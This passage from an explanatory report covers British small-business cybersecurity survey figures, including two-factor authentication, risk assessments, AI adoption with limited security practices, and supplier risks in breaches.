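Between the last two British surveys, some precautions became more common among small firms and others became less common. The share of micro businesses that required two-factor authentication, a second login check, rose from 35% to 43%, and the share with an outside security provider rose from 39% to 44%. But among firms with 10 to 49 employees, the share that assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. More than half of micro businesses still did not require two-factor authentication, which would have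 stopped the attacker who guessed firewall passwords in early 2026.

About 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had any security practices for managing its risks. Some limited the risk by giving AI very little to do. One small firm's only AI was a restricted chatbot on its website, which an interviewee compared to "talking to our website", and an attacker would gain little from controlling it. WeLiveSecurity reports that in ESET's survey of small and mid-size businesses, rules on AI were more common at firms that had already had a security incident.

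Small firms pay even less attention to their suppliers. Third parties were involved in 55% of the small-firm breaches in Verizon's data, for example through a flaw in a vendor's software or a break-in at a company that held the firm's data. Yet only 12% of British micro businesses and 22% of British businesses with 10 to 49 employees had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.
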